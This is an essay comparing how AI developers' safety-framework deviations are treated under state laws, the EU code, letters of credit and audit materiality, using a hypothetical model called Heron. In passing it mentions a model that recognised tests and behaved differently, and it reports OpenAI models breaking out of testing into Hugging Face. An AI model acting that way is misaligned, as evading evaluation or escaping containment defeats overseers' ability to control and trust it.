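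The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same duty to comply and good-faith exception as California's law, but it requires a more specific framework. In California, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and internal use. In New York, it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A promise to take a risk-based approach to testing might satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend in New York. A more detailed framework also creates more possible deviations, because a reviewer has more to compare with the developer's conduct.

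New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the act. The act has a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to clarify in advance some questions that California leaves to its attorney general and the courts.

The RAISE Act's definition of "deploy" bears on the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partner organisations that use a model to protect their own software are third parties, so giving them access would probably count as deployment. However, the definition applies to duties in the act itself, so a phrase such as "publicly deploy" in a developer's framework could still have a narrower meaning.

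### Substantial compliance in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to comply with their frameworks from 1 January 2028 and sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

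Illinois adds an annual independent audit, also starting in 2028. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the act's framework requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Where applicable, the report must also describe "material deviations", explain "any deviation and its rationale" and recommend improvements.

The act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". "Any deviation" could mean every deviation or only the material ones. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the auditor as explaining each deviation if the developer has not substantially complied. On that reading, the report might not have to explain the smaller lapses of a developer that passed overall. But the act's words "if applicable" don't tie the explanation to the overall verdict, so an auditor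 could reasonably explain deviations in either case.

It is also unclear whether a developer can comply substantially and still have a material deviation. Suppose Heron's developer met 59 of 60 requirements but skipped the attack exercise by an outside team. An auditor who looks at the whole framework might find substantial compliance, while one who asks whether the missing exercise could have changed the release decision might not.

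The word "rationale" suggests that legislators had deliberate deviations in mind, since a team that forgot to run a test can explain the lapse but has no rationale for it. A team that granted itself a waiver should have a written rationale. The requirement therefore gives developers a reason to record why they are departing from the framework at the time, which helps an auditor distinguish a considered exception from an excuse written months later.

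Auditors will probably be the first to decide what these terms mean in practice, once the audit requirement begins in 2028. The act tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That wording is familiar from financial auditing, where accountants judge an error by whether it could influence people who rely on the accounts. Accountants can measure an error against profit, but a safety framework has no comparable figure for judging a skipped test.

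The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act, has no express power to define either term. It must recommend any changes to the act in an annual report, but the first report isn't due until 1 January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins. The legislature could define the terms sooner, and the attorney general could publish guidance. If neither does, auditors may apply different thresholds to similar lapses.

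The act partly protects auditors' independence by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and by barring payment that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year, so an auditor risks losing the work if it treats many deviations as material.

A favourable audit doesn't prevent a lawsuit, because the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework and doesn't contain the word "substantially". An auditor could find substantial compliance but still list three deviations, and the attorney general, who receives a redacted copy of the report, could seek a penalty for each. If the three counted as one first violation and two later ones, the maximum total penalty would be $7 million. Developers therefore have a reason to argue for leaving small deviations out of the report.

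The one strict gate in Illinois is a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, address, main owners and contact people, and failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day. New York has a similar requirement. In both states, it is unlawful to operate a model without the required statement, whereas a missing safety test only exposes the developer to a penalty.

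### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones. The European Commission presents the Safety and Security chapter of its voluntary code of practice as a way for these providers to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

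The code includes a condition for release that the state laws lack. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate what the model can do. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must add safeguards, reassess the model, and restrict, withhold or recall it as necessary.

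The company still makes this judgment itself, under criteria in its own framework. But for the main risks, those criteria must include measurable levels. The company must also justify its conclusion in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report also describes the tests and safeguards.

The code also permits several kinds of deviation, or prevents them from arising.

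| Situation | What the code allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated assessment | The company may reuse parts of an earlier assessment | They must still suit the model's risks |
| Different security measure | The company may replace certain listed measures | The substitute must achieve the same objective, and the Model Report must explain how |
| Late Model Report | The company may submit it up to 15 business days late | The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must provide an interim report without delay |

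The allowance for late reports is a tolerance written as a rule, like the fourteen-day allowance for late reassessments suggested earlier. A company knows in advance how late it may be and what it must provide in the meantime, although the AI Office has to judge whether the company is acting in good faith.

Under the code's principle of proportionality, how closely a company examines a risk and how much it writes down should match the size of the risk. The principle doesn't give a company general permission to skip steps it considers minor. A separate recital praises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and suggests that other companies consider adopting them. The recital expresses a principle, however, and only the clause on security measures lets a company depart from specific measures.

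According to another recital, the whole chapter should be interpreted in light of its objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer could cite this to excuse a harmless lapse, but a regulator could also cite it against a developer that ran every required test on a model that had recognised the tests and behaved differently because of them.

Signatories must review their adherence to their own frameworks at least every 12 months. The review covers "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence", so a company has to record small deviations as well as large ones. If the deviations point to future lapses, the company must also plan how to prevent them. The code expressly gives the AI Office access to frameworks and Model Reports but has no such clause for these reviews, so a list of deviations may stay inside the company unless the office asks for it.

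Materiality matters most when a released model changes. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can have this effect. The signatory can argue about whether a change is material, but if it is, and the signatory made it deliberately, it must finish the update and a new full assessment before offering the changed version.

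The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A recall could take a model off the market, whereas the three state laws impose only financial penalties for breaking a framework.

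### A clean result three days late

Suppose Heron's framework requires a hacking evaluation before release. The team releases Heron on Monday and finishes the evaluation on Thursday, and the model turns out to be well below the danger threshold.

| Regime | Is there a violation? | What the clean result changes |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, because the developer didn't comply with its framework | It may reduce the penalty |
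| New York, from 2027 | Yes, for the same reason | It may reduce the penalty |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, although the auditor may find substantial compliance | It may reduce the penalty and help persuade the auditor that the deviation wasn't material |
| EU code | The developer breaks the code if the evaluation was part of the full assessment due before release | It supports leaving the model on the market, but doesn't cure the late assessment |

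The European allowance of 15 business days wouldn't cover this delay, because it applies to submitting the Model Report, and the interim report must already contain a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable. The allowance could apply if the team had finished the evaluation before release and only the write-up were three days late. If an earlier evaluation was still adequate for Heron, the delay might not deviate from the code at all, though the developer would still have broken the promise in its own framework.

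In the three states, the developer's public statements could create a second violation. If the developer claimed in its transparency report on Monday that it had completed every required test, that claim was false and probably material. The good-faith exception might protect the developer if its staff had reasonably misread a test log, but not if they knew the evaluation was still running.

Giving the clean result much weight would also reward luck, because nobody knew on Monday how the evaluation would turn out. Another developer could take the same risk and learn on Thursday that its model had crossed the threshold. The state laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court could consider the risk the developer took on Monday as well as what it found out later. If courts look only at the harm that followed, most developers that skip a test will pay small penalties, because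 most skipped tests would probably have found no problem.

### Enforcing a document that the developer can change

A developer that expects the hacking evaluation to be late could amend its framework on Sunday to allow the evaluation to be finished within a week after release. Monday's release would then arguably comply with the state laws. The developer would have 30 days to publish a material amendment and its justification, so people could use Heron for almost a month before the public learned that the rule had changed. A court might decide that the published version applies until the developer publishes the amended one, but the wording of the three laws leaves this unclear.

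The EU code makes this tactic less useful. Signatories must explain each change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. More importantly, the code itself requires a full assessment before release, so a company can't remove that requirement by editing its framework.

The state penalties are small compared with the cost of postponing an important launch. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. For larger companies the share is even smaller. A developer that cared only about money would often release the model and risk the fine.

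Even a small penalty could encourage the loose drafting described earlier, because rewording a promise is so easy. A lawyer who wants to limit the company's liability might also move an exact deadline from the framework into an internal manual. A vaguer framework makes it harder to prove that the company made a false statement about complying with it. The laws may therefore do more to weaken the promises than to make developers keep them.

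In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal purposes, which covers internal use only "in some cases". That decision fits this incentive, but the company may have had other reasons, and developers used vague wording before any law applied. Nobody seems to have tested whether frameworks became less precise after SB 53 took effect.

Some provisions have the opposite effect. Under state law, a developer's framework must cover all ten listed topics, and New York's demand for detail should make vague answers riskier. Developers must also justify material changes, and critics can examine those justifications. But none of these provisions sets a minimum level of safety. A developer could specify a weak test in great detail and comply by running it.

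The White House accord of September 2026 also sets no standard for how serious a deviation from internal controls must be to count as a violation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a "statement of principles" about "robust internal controls".

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No court appears to have ruled yet on how strictly to read the duty to comply with a framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and served a subpoena on the company in late September. He said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that his department was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws.

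On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls this conduct a public nuisance and a violation of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments.

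These claims rest on general laws that don't depend on what a company promised in its framework, so the suit may not show how courts will read SB 53. General claims also help the state here, because OpenAI might have been able to argue that the escape broke no promise in its framework. The safeguard disputed in February didn't cover evaluations. The state instead alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous.

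A strict release gate would therefore give a developer only limited legal protection. It could prevent violations of the framework, but a developer that met every requirement could still face a claim that its testing was dangerous. New York and Illinois expressly preserve duties under other laws, so complying with a framework doesn't replace those duties there either.

California's handling of the first real framework case could influence the other states, whose duty to comply uses nearly the same words. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicts that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A penalty for a harmless three-day delay would encourage developers to build strict gates or to remove exact deadlines from their frameworks. If the attorney general pursued only lapses that could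 have hidden a danger, he would in effect create a materiality threshold that the legislature did not write.

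## Letters of credit: a strict rule with routine waivers

International trade has long combined a strict written rule with lenient enforcement. Banks check exporters' paperwork against exact requirements and find fault with most of it, yet the exporters nearly always get paid. The buyer, whose own money is at stake, excuses the faults.

### From shipment to payment

Suppose an exporter in Brazil sells 1,000 tonnes of sugar to a refiner in Morocco for $500,000. The refiner doesn't want to pay until the sugar has shipped, but the exporter wants to be paid before then. So the refiner asks its bank to issue a letter of credit, the bank's own promise to pay the exporter if it receives specified documents by a set date. The documents usually include an invoice, an insurance certificate and a bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the goods.

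The exporter ships the sugar, collects the documents and presents them to the refiner's bank, often through another bank in Brazil. The refiner's bank compares the documents with the credit and does not inspect the sugar. If the documents match, it must pay, even if the refiner has changed its mind or complains about the quality. Fraud is the main exception. The refiner then reimburses the bank and receives the bill of lading, which it needs to collect the cargo.

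If the documents don't match, the bank can refuse to pay. The exporter may correct and resubmit them before the deadline, or the refiner may waive the deviation, which the trade calls a discrepancy.

### Documents that are almost the same

The classic statement of strict compliance comes from the House of Lords in *Equitable Trust v Dawson Partners* (1927). Buyers of vanilla beans had asked for a quality certificate from more than one expert. An error in a coded telegram changed "experts" to "expert", and the bank paid on one expert's certificate. The seller had shipped mostly rubbish. The bank could not recover its money from the buyers because, in Lord Sumner's words, there was no room for documents "almost the same, or which will do just as well".

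*Rayner v Hambro's Bank* (1943) took the doctrine further. The credit called for Coromandel groundnuts, and the bill of lading was for machine-shelled groundnut kernels. London traders knew these were two names for the same goods, but the Court of Appeal held that the bank was right to refuse payment. The court did not expect a bank to know the vocabulary of each of the thousands of trades it finances.

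In the vanilla case, a deviation that looked trivial accompanied a serious fraud, although a second expert might have missed the fraud too. In the groundnut case, the deviation was only a matter of wording. A bank clerk who saw only the documents could not have told which deviation accompanied a fraud.

Some American courts were more forgiving. In *Banco Español v State Street* (1967), a federal appeals court accepted an inspection certificate that did not use the required wording. In *Flagship Cruises v New England Merchants* (1978), the same court reasoned that a difference did not matter if it could not have misled the bank to its detriment. Commentators called this standard substantial compliance.

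Most courts preferred the strict rule, and the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, also requires strict compliance. Under section 5-108, set out in the New York State Senate's *Issuer's rights and obligations*, a bank must pay if a presentation of documents appears "on its face strictly to comply" with the credit. Otherwise it must refuse, unless it has agreed otherwise with the buyer.

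One reason for the strict rule is that it makes the checker's job easier. Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, explains that a precise standard lets bankers decide with little investigation, because they don't have to learn their customers' business well enough to tell major discrepancies from minor ones. Like other exact rules, a strict rule also makes disputes cheaper to settle.

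Katz (2000) reports in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism* that banks lobbied for the freedom to insist on strict compliance while waiving it broadly in practice. They feared that a general duty of good faith would force them to waive consistently, or to pay whenever documents substantially conformed.

Even the American rule tolerates some small discrepancies. According to the official comment on section 5-108, reproduced in the D.C. Code, strict compliance does not mean "slavish conformity". A seller could collect even though the payment demand had "122-5" where the credit had "122-S", and a document addressed to "Jeneral Motors" would also comply. Judges measure compliance by what banks normally accept. Banks must also disregard any condition they can't check from documents, such as a ban on ships more than 15 years old.

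### Tolerances in the rules

Most international letters of credit follow rules published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation. The current version, UCP 600, dates from 2007. According to the ICC Banking Commission's *Reducing discrepancy rates under Documentary Credits* (2022), documents must accord with the credit, the rules and standard banking practice. The paper notes that UCP 600 never uses the term "strict compliance", and describes the belief that documents must strictly comply with the credit as a misunderstanding.

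Article 14 of UCP 600 contains the most general tolerance. Data in one document must not conflict with data in another or in the credit, but need not be identical to it. Documents other than the invoice may describe the goods in general terms. The groundnut bill of lading might therefore pass today if the bank saw no conflict between the two names.

Under Article 30, if a credit states a quantity by weight or volume, the seller may ship up to 5% more or less, provided the total claimed does not exceed the credit amount. The word "about" or "approximately" widens the margin to 10% on the figure it qualifies. The table applies these margins to the sugar sale, at $500 a tonne, under a credit that forbids partial shipments.

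| Shipment | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 970 tonnes | $485,000 | Complies, and the bank pays $485,000 |
| 940 tonnes | $470,000 | Discrepant, because it is 6% short |
| 1,030 tonnes | $515,000 | The quantity complies, but the bank pays no more than $500,000 |
| 1,030 tonnes, where the credit has "about" before both the quantity and the amount | $515,000 | Complies, and the bank pays $515,000 |

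In the third row, the exporter has to collect the last $15,000 directly from the refiner, because a tolerance on quantity doesn't increase what the bank has promised to pay. The 5% margin doesn't apply to goods counted in packages or single items, so if the credit were for 1,000 pumps, a shipment of 999 would be discrepant.

Under Article 16, a bank that objects must send a single notice listing every discrepancy within five banking days, according to Mahmud's *UCP 600 Article 16 Explained*. The bank can't rely on a discrepancy that it leaves off the notice or reports late. This stops it from raising a new objection each time the seller fixes the last one. The bank may ask the buyer for a waiver in the meantime, but this doesn't extend the deadline.

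### What happened to 500 presentations

The best evidence of how the rule works in practice comes from Mann's *The role of letters of credit in payment transactions* (Michigan Law Review, 2000). In 1999 Mann visited five banks in the United States and recorded 100 transactions at each, half imports and half exports. In 73% of the transactions, the documents had at least one discrepancy with the credit. Buyers waived the discrepancies and paid in full in all but one of these cases.

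As in the earlier calculation for a strict release gate, small error rates are enough to put errors in most presentations. If each of 50 details independently had a 2.6% chance of being wrong, only about 27% of presentations would have no errors.

Few of the discrepancies suggested that anything was wrong with the goods. Using Mann's data, Katz reports that almost 60% were technical defects with little bearing on the bargain. Mann classed another 28% as substantive, but more than half of those were late or short shipments, which a buyer may not mind. According to Gillette, only 4% concerned an incorrect shipment.

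Mann relied on the banks' own records of discrepancies, and the banks may have flagged too many. Gillette argues that a bank has good reason to call a doubtful document discrepant, because a customer who doesn't care can waive the discrepancy. A customer who would have refused to waive it is much harder to placate once the bank has paid.

The near-perfect waiver rate may also partly reflect how carefully exporters choose to prepare their paperwork. If they are careless mainly when they trust the buyer, the sample contains few discrepancies that a hostile buyer could have used to avoid paying. Mann found that American exporters complied more often when they sold to less-developed countries. That fits this explanation, but Gillette notes that it also fits Mann's own theory.

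### Why anyone pays for a right that rarely applies

Mann was puzzled that companies buy a bank's promise and then fail to meet its conditions. A letter of credit costs about a quarter of one percent of the sale price, or $2,500 on a sale of $1 million. An exporter that presents documents that don't meet the letter's terms depends on the buyer's goodwill, as it would have without the letter.

His answer is that the letter mainly gives the exporter information about the buyer. A bank knows its customers and would rather not issue credits for those who withhold payment on a pretext, so its willingness to issue one indicates that the buyer is reliable, whether or not the documents later comply. In some countries, the letter also helps convince officials that the sale is real and not a way around currency controls.

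Katz and Gillette, who both replied to Mann in the same issue, accept that letters of credit carry information but doubt that this explains their use. A bank could vouch for its customer much more cheaply in an ordinary letter of reference. Gillette adds that the exporter has little need to know whether the buyer can pay, since the bank has taken over the debt. He also notes that the people Mann interviewed were bankers, who could be expected to call their product useful.

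Katz uses a calculation to show why the legal promise still matters. If reputation alone makes a bank honour a $1 million credit, the bank must stand to lose $1 million in future profits by refusing. A bank that issues 1,000 credits a year, discounts future profits at 10% and would lose 5% of its business needs an extra profit of $2,000 on each credit (2,000 × 1,000 × 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = $1 million), which is most of the fee. If one credit in 50 led to a lawsuit costing $50,000, legal enforcement would cost only $1,000 per credit. The inputs are guesses, but they make it implausible that banks honour credits only to protect their reputations.

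On Katz's account, the strict conditions are a threat that the parties seldom have to carry out. Through calls, samples and market gossip, the refiner gets a fair idea of whether the sugar is good. It couldn't prove this in court, but it can prove that a certificate is missing. If the sugar seems good, the refiner waives the defect and both sides save on paperwork. If the sugar seems bad, the refiner can refuse to waive it, which gives the exporter a reason to ship good sugar. An exporter who expects a dispute can still protect itself by producing perfect documents.

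Corré (2000), in *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence*, gives a more mundane explanation for the errors. The employee who assembles the documents usually had no part in negotiating the credit and needs time to find out exactly what it requires. If buyers nearly always waive discrepancies, the exporter may save money by sending its standard set of papers. Buyers have reason to waive them because they still owe the price under the sale contract and may want to trade with the exporter again.

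### A right to renegotiate

On a less friendly reading, each discrepancy gives the buyer a chance to renegotiate the price. Suppose sugar falls from $500 to $400 a tonne while the cargo is at sea, and the bill of lading is dated one day late. The refiner can refuse the documents and buy the same amount elsewhere for $400,000. The exporter may then accept $450,000 rather than find another buyer for a cargo already in a foreign port. If the price had risen to $600, the refiner would have waived the same late date at once.

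Bankers saw something like this during the financial crisis. In early 2009 the ICC published excerpts from a survey of 122 banks in 59 countries. Among respondents acting as the buyer's bank, 20% reported more pressure from customers to refuse documents, mainly because commodity prices were falling. Among those handling documents on the seller's side, 48% had seen more refusals they considered spurious or questionable. These are banks' impressions, and banks on the seller's side have a reason to find refusals questionable. Still, a fall in price doesn't change whether goods meet the contract, so falling prices can't explain the refusals unless some buyers used discrepancies as an excuse.

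Katz expects the buyer's bank to prevent this, because exporters will charge more to deal with a bank known for pedantry. Gillette is less confident, and points to many court cases in which banks seem to have favoured their own customers over foreign sellers.

Mann's finding of full payment doesn't rule out quiet renegotiation either. An anecdote on the blog of Shipping Solutions, an export software company, describes an importer of pool cues who held back each waiver for a day or two and asked the Taiwanese factory for a discount on a future shipment. Mann's method would miss that discount, because a bank's file on the current shipment would show only a waiver and payment in full. The factory eventually sent him a box of tree branches, which the bank couldn't have noticed because banks read only documents.

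### Refusal rates since Mann's study

The ICC Banking Commission estimated in 2022 that banks refuse between 65% and 80% of documents on first presentation. An older estimate from USCIB, the ICC's American affiliate, was 60% to 70%, under the rules in force before UCP 600. Neither organisation explains its method, so the estimates don't establish whether the rate rose, but they are no evidence that the gentler wording of UCP 600, introduced in 2007, lowered it. In a 2017 ICC survey, 58.9% of respondents reported no change in refusals, 26.7% a decrease and 12.3% an increase.

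The tolerances may have had little effect because they don't cover the most common faults. Many exporters ship late, present documents late or let the credit expire, and rules about conflicting data don't help with missed deadlines. Routine waivers also remove much of the reason to improve. The earlier argument that staff learn to be punctual under a strict gate depends on lateness having serious consequences, but here it usually leads to a fee and a few days' delay.

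Discrepancy fees are themselves a problem, because an examiner who earns money from each deviation will tend to find more of them. Banks introduced the fees to cover the extra work, but the Banking Commission reports complaints that some banks now treat them as an essential source of revenue, and it allows that there may be abuse. It also acknowledges that some refusals are invalid because the examiner didn't know the rules or the credit was unclear.

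The ICC's remedy is better drafting and training. It advises banks and their customers to ask whether every requirement in a credit is necessary. By spring 2026, its national committees had voted against revising UCP 600, as reported in GTR's *Banking Commission to focus on education after vote against rulebook revision*, and the ICC had set up a working group on the recurring causes of discrepancies.

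### Who may waive

Under section 5-108, the bank owes its duty to refuse discrepant documents only to the buyer. If the buyer waives a discrepancy, "no other party to the transaction can complain", according to the comment in the D.C. Code. This is reasonable because the buyer will have to pay for whatever is on the ship. A bank that pays without the buyer's consent bears the loss. In *Oei v Citibank*, summarised by the ICC, a bank had paid a fraudulent seller on documents that did not conform. The court held that the payment, as well as the fraud, had caused the buyers' loss.

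An AI developer fills all three roles at its own release gate. Its staff assemble the evidence as the exporter does, examine it as the bank does, and decide whether to waive a requirement as the refiner does. If the invented model Heron helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will have had no part in that decision. They will bear the loss, as the refiner would, but unlike the refiner they could not have refused the waiver.

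An outsider can also learn less from a developer's waiver than from a refiner's. By waiving, the refiner gives up an excuse not to pay, so its decision is some evidence that it thinks the sugar is good. A developer that waives a missing test gets to launch sooner, so it has a reason to waive whether or not it thinks the model is safe. The high waiver rate in trade therefore doesn't support letting developers waive their own safety requirements.

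Some requirements at an AI gate protect only the customer. A hospital could agree to accept Heron before the developer has finished testing how well it handles billing codes. Similarly, importers sometimes give their bank what Shipping Solutions calls a "blanket waiver" for certain discrepancies from named suppliers. But the hospital could not act on everyone else's behalf to waive a test of whether Heron can help with biological weapons. Only a public body could plausibly do that, and an official with this power would be open to the business influence discussed earlier.

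The refiner also risks only roughly the price of one cargo when it waives a discrepancy, and it sees the sugar within weeks, so it soon learns which exporters deserve lenient treatment. But a developer could waive a hundred tests without learning which omission was dangerous, because serious harm may be rare or slow to appear.

For the same reason, the rule that a bank loses any objection it doesn't raise in time would be dangerous at a release gate. In trade, the rule settles who pays a known sum. A developer that adopted it would have to release a model if a reviewer didn't notice a failed safeguard within five days.

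Other parts of the procedure would transfer well. Reviewers could list every deviation in one written notice before anyone discusses which to excuse, so that small shortfalls are considered together. Someone other than the person who finds a deviation could judge its importance. A waiver could apply to one release only, as under section 5-108, where past waivers give a seller no right to expect another. A framework could also set separate limits, as article 30 does, allowing a test to finish slightly late but never allowing the estimated risk to exceed its ceiling.

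Trade finance also has a way to settle disputes over whether a deviation exists. Under the ICC's Docdex system, three independent experts decide whether documents are discrepant, according to Euromoney's *Discrepant documents add to trade finance counterparty risk*. A similar panel could have ruled on whether Anthropic's partners had received Claude Mythos Preview through a public deployment, or which column of OpenAI's table contained the requirement. The panel would need to rule within days to be useful before a launch. It would decide only whether the developer had met the requirement, not whether anyone may excuse a failure to meet it.

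## Materiality in financial auditing

Financial auditors accept some errors by default, whereas banks that handle letters of credit start from a strict rule and let the buyer excuse faults. An auditor certifies only that a company's accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors that would matter to the people who rely on them. American courts and regulators have been refining that idea for fifty years, and researchers have had enough data to check whether companies abuse it.

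### From a benchmark to a list of errors

Many auditors customarily take 5% of expected pre-tax profit as the size of error that matters for the accounts as a whole. For a company expecting $10 million, that is $500,000. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Its auditing standard *AS 2105* requires the auditor to plan her work around a specified amount but doesn't prescribe a percentage. She must set lower amounts for any accounts where a smaller error could sway an investor, such as those recording dealings in which someone has a conflict of interest.

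She also sets a lower threshold for individual accounts, called tolerable misstatement, of say $350,000. Auditors check only samples, so the lower figure leaves room for errors they miss. She finds three errors, each overstating profit by $180,000, and the company would rather not correct them. None is material by size alone, but together they total $540,000, which is over the limit for the accounts as a whole, so the company must correct at least one. If it corrects only one, $360,000 of known error remains, and the accounts stay under the limit only if undetected errors come to less than $140,000. A careful auditor would probably ask for a second correction.

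The auditor must consider errors from earlier years when setting the working threshold, so a company with a history of errors will usually get a lower one.

### The reasonable investor

The legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five people on its board, and TSC's shareholders then voted to sell National all of TSC's assets. One shareholder sued because the document asking for their votes had omitted facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

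A lower court had called a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. Importance also depends on what else readers know. The document had already disclosed the 34% stake and the five board members, so the Court declined to rule, without a trial, that the missing job title was material.

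By the equivalent standard, a deviation at a release gate would be material if a reasonable person deciding on the release would probably consider it important. If Heron's developer skipped a test of the model's hacking ability, that would nearly always be material, even before anyone knew what the test would have found, but a signature that arrived a day late would rarely be.

The Court added that doubts should be resolved in favour of the shareholders, partly because management controls what the document contains. An AI developer similarly controls the evidence about its own deviations. By the same reasoning, the developer should have to treat a deviation as material if nobody can tell whether it matters.

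### Why 5% is only a first step

By the late 1990s, some companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They gave the example of a hypothetical company whose errors overstated its profit by 4%, which management and the auditor had judged immaterial because it was below 5%. The staff accepted a percentage threshold as a first step in assessing materiality, but said that relying on it alone had no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

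One reason is that a small error can greatly change how people read the accounts. Suppose a company with revenue of $200 million lost $100,000, but an error of $150,000, less than 0.1% of revenue, makes it report a profit of $50,000. The staff listed similar cases, in which a small error hides a missed earnings forecast, conceals the breach of a loan condition, or raises managers' pay by triggering a bonus. A small error may also conceal an unlawful transaction, in which case the amount is a poor measure of how serious the matter is.

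In most of these cases, the true figure is close to a threshold that someone will act on. Distance from the threshold matters in the same way for AI. If a test understates Heron's hacking ability by two percentage points, the error hardly matters when the model is thirty points below the capability threshold, but it could determine whether Heron is released when the model is one point below.

Intent is another reason to look beyond the percentage. Managers who deliberately misstate profit by 4% presumably think that 4% matters to investors. If the staff had accepted any error below 5%, they would in effect have allowed managers to move profits up or down by nearly that much each year. The staff also refused to let errors cancel out. If revenue is materially overstated, overstating expenses by the same amount makes profit correct, but revenue is still materially misstated.

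The staff did not require companies to correct every clerical slip, and the bulletin quotes a former SEC chairman's remark that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". But if a known error costs little to correct, leaving it is unlikely to be reasonable. A release gate could adopt the same approach, so that a team would spend an hour collecting a missing signature instead of arguing about whether its absence was material.

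The PCAOB concedes that it is ordinarily impractical to design audit procedures to catch errors that are material only for qualitative reasons. An auditor can calculate how many invoices to sample to find a $500,000 error, but no sample size guarantees that she will notice a $5,000 bribe.

### Twenty a year, a hundred in total

Small errors can also build up over several years. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that records $20 too much expense each year, along with a liability for money it doesn't owe. Suppose that an error of $50 would be material.

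| Year | Error in that year's expense | Error in the liability at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $20 | $60 |
| 4 | $20 | $80 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 |

Companies that used the rollover method looked only at the middle column, so they found an immaterial error every year. Under the iron curtain method, a company looks at the right-hand column and has to act in year three.

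Correcting the error in year five also distorts that year's expense. Removing the whole $100 liability at once reduces the expense by $100, but only $20 of this belongs to year five, so the expense is $80 too low. Some companies had used this as a reason to leave the false liability in their accounts indefinitely. The iron curtain method alone has the opposite weakness, because it does not count the $80 as an error.

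The staff therefore told companies to measure every error both ways and adjust the accounts if either result is material. If the $80 distortion would be material, the company corrects the figures for earlier years instead, even though the error was immaterial in each of those years. It can do this the next time it publishes those figures, without reissuing the old reports.

The yearly measure can also be larger. In the staff's other example, a company recorded $110 of sales a year too early in the previous year and $50 a year too early this year. The error in the closing balance is $50, but this year's sales are $60 too low. If the limit were $55, only the rollover method would catch the error. Both bulletins are still in use, and *Evaluating and correcting financial statement errors*, a guide from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, lists them among the rules to apply.

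AI developers face the same problem when they update a released model. Suppose Heron's framework requires a new full assessment after a gain of five points on a hacking benchmark, and the developer ships five updates that each add four points. If staff compare each update only with the one before, none triggers an assessment, although the model has gained twenty points since its last full assessment. If they also compared each update with the last fully assessed version, the second update would trigger a new assessment.

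### Grading controls by what could have gone wrong

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires listed companies to report each year on whether their internal controls work. A control is a check that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. Accountants grade the failure of a control separately from any error it lets through.

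| Grade | Meaning | Who has to learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control may fail to prevent or catch errors in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee the accounts | The board's audit committee |
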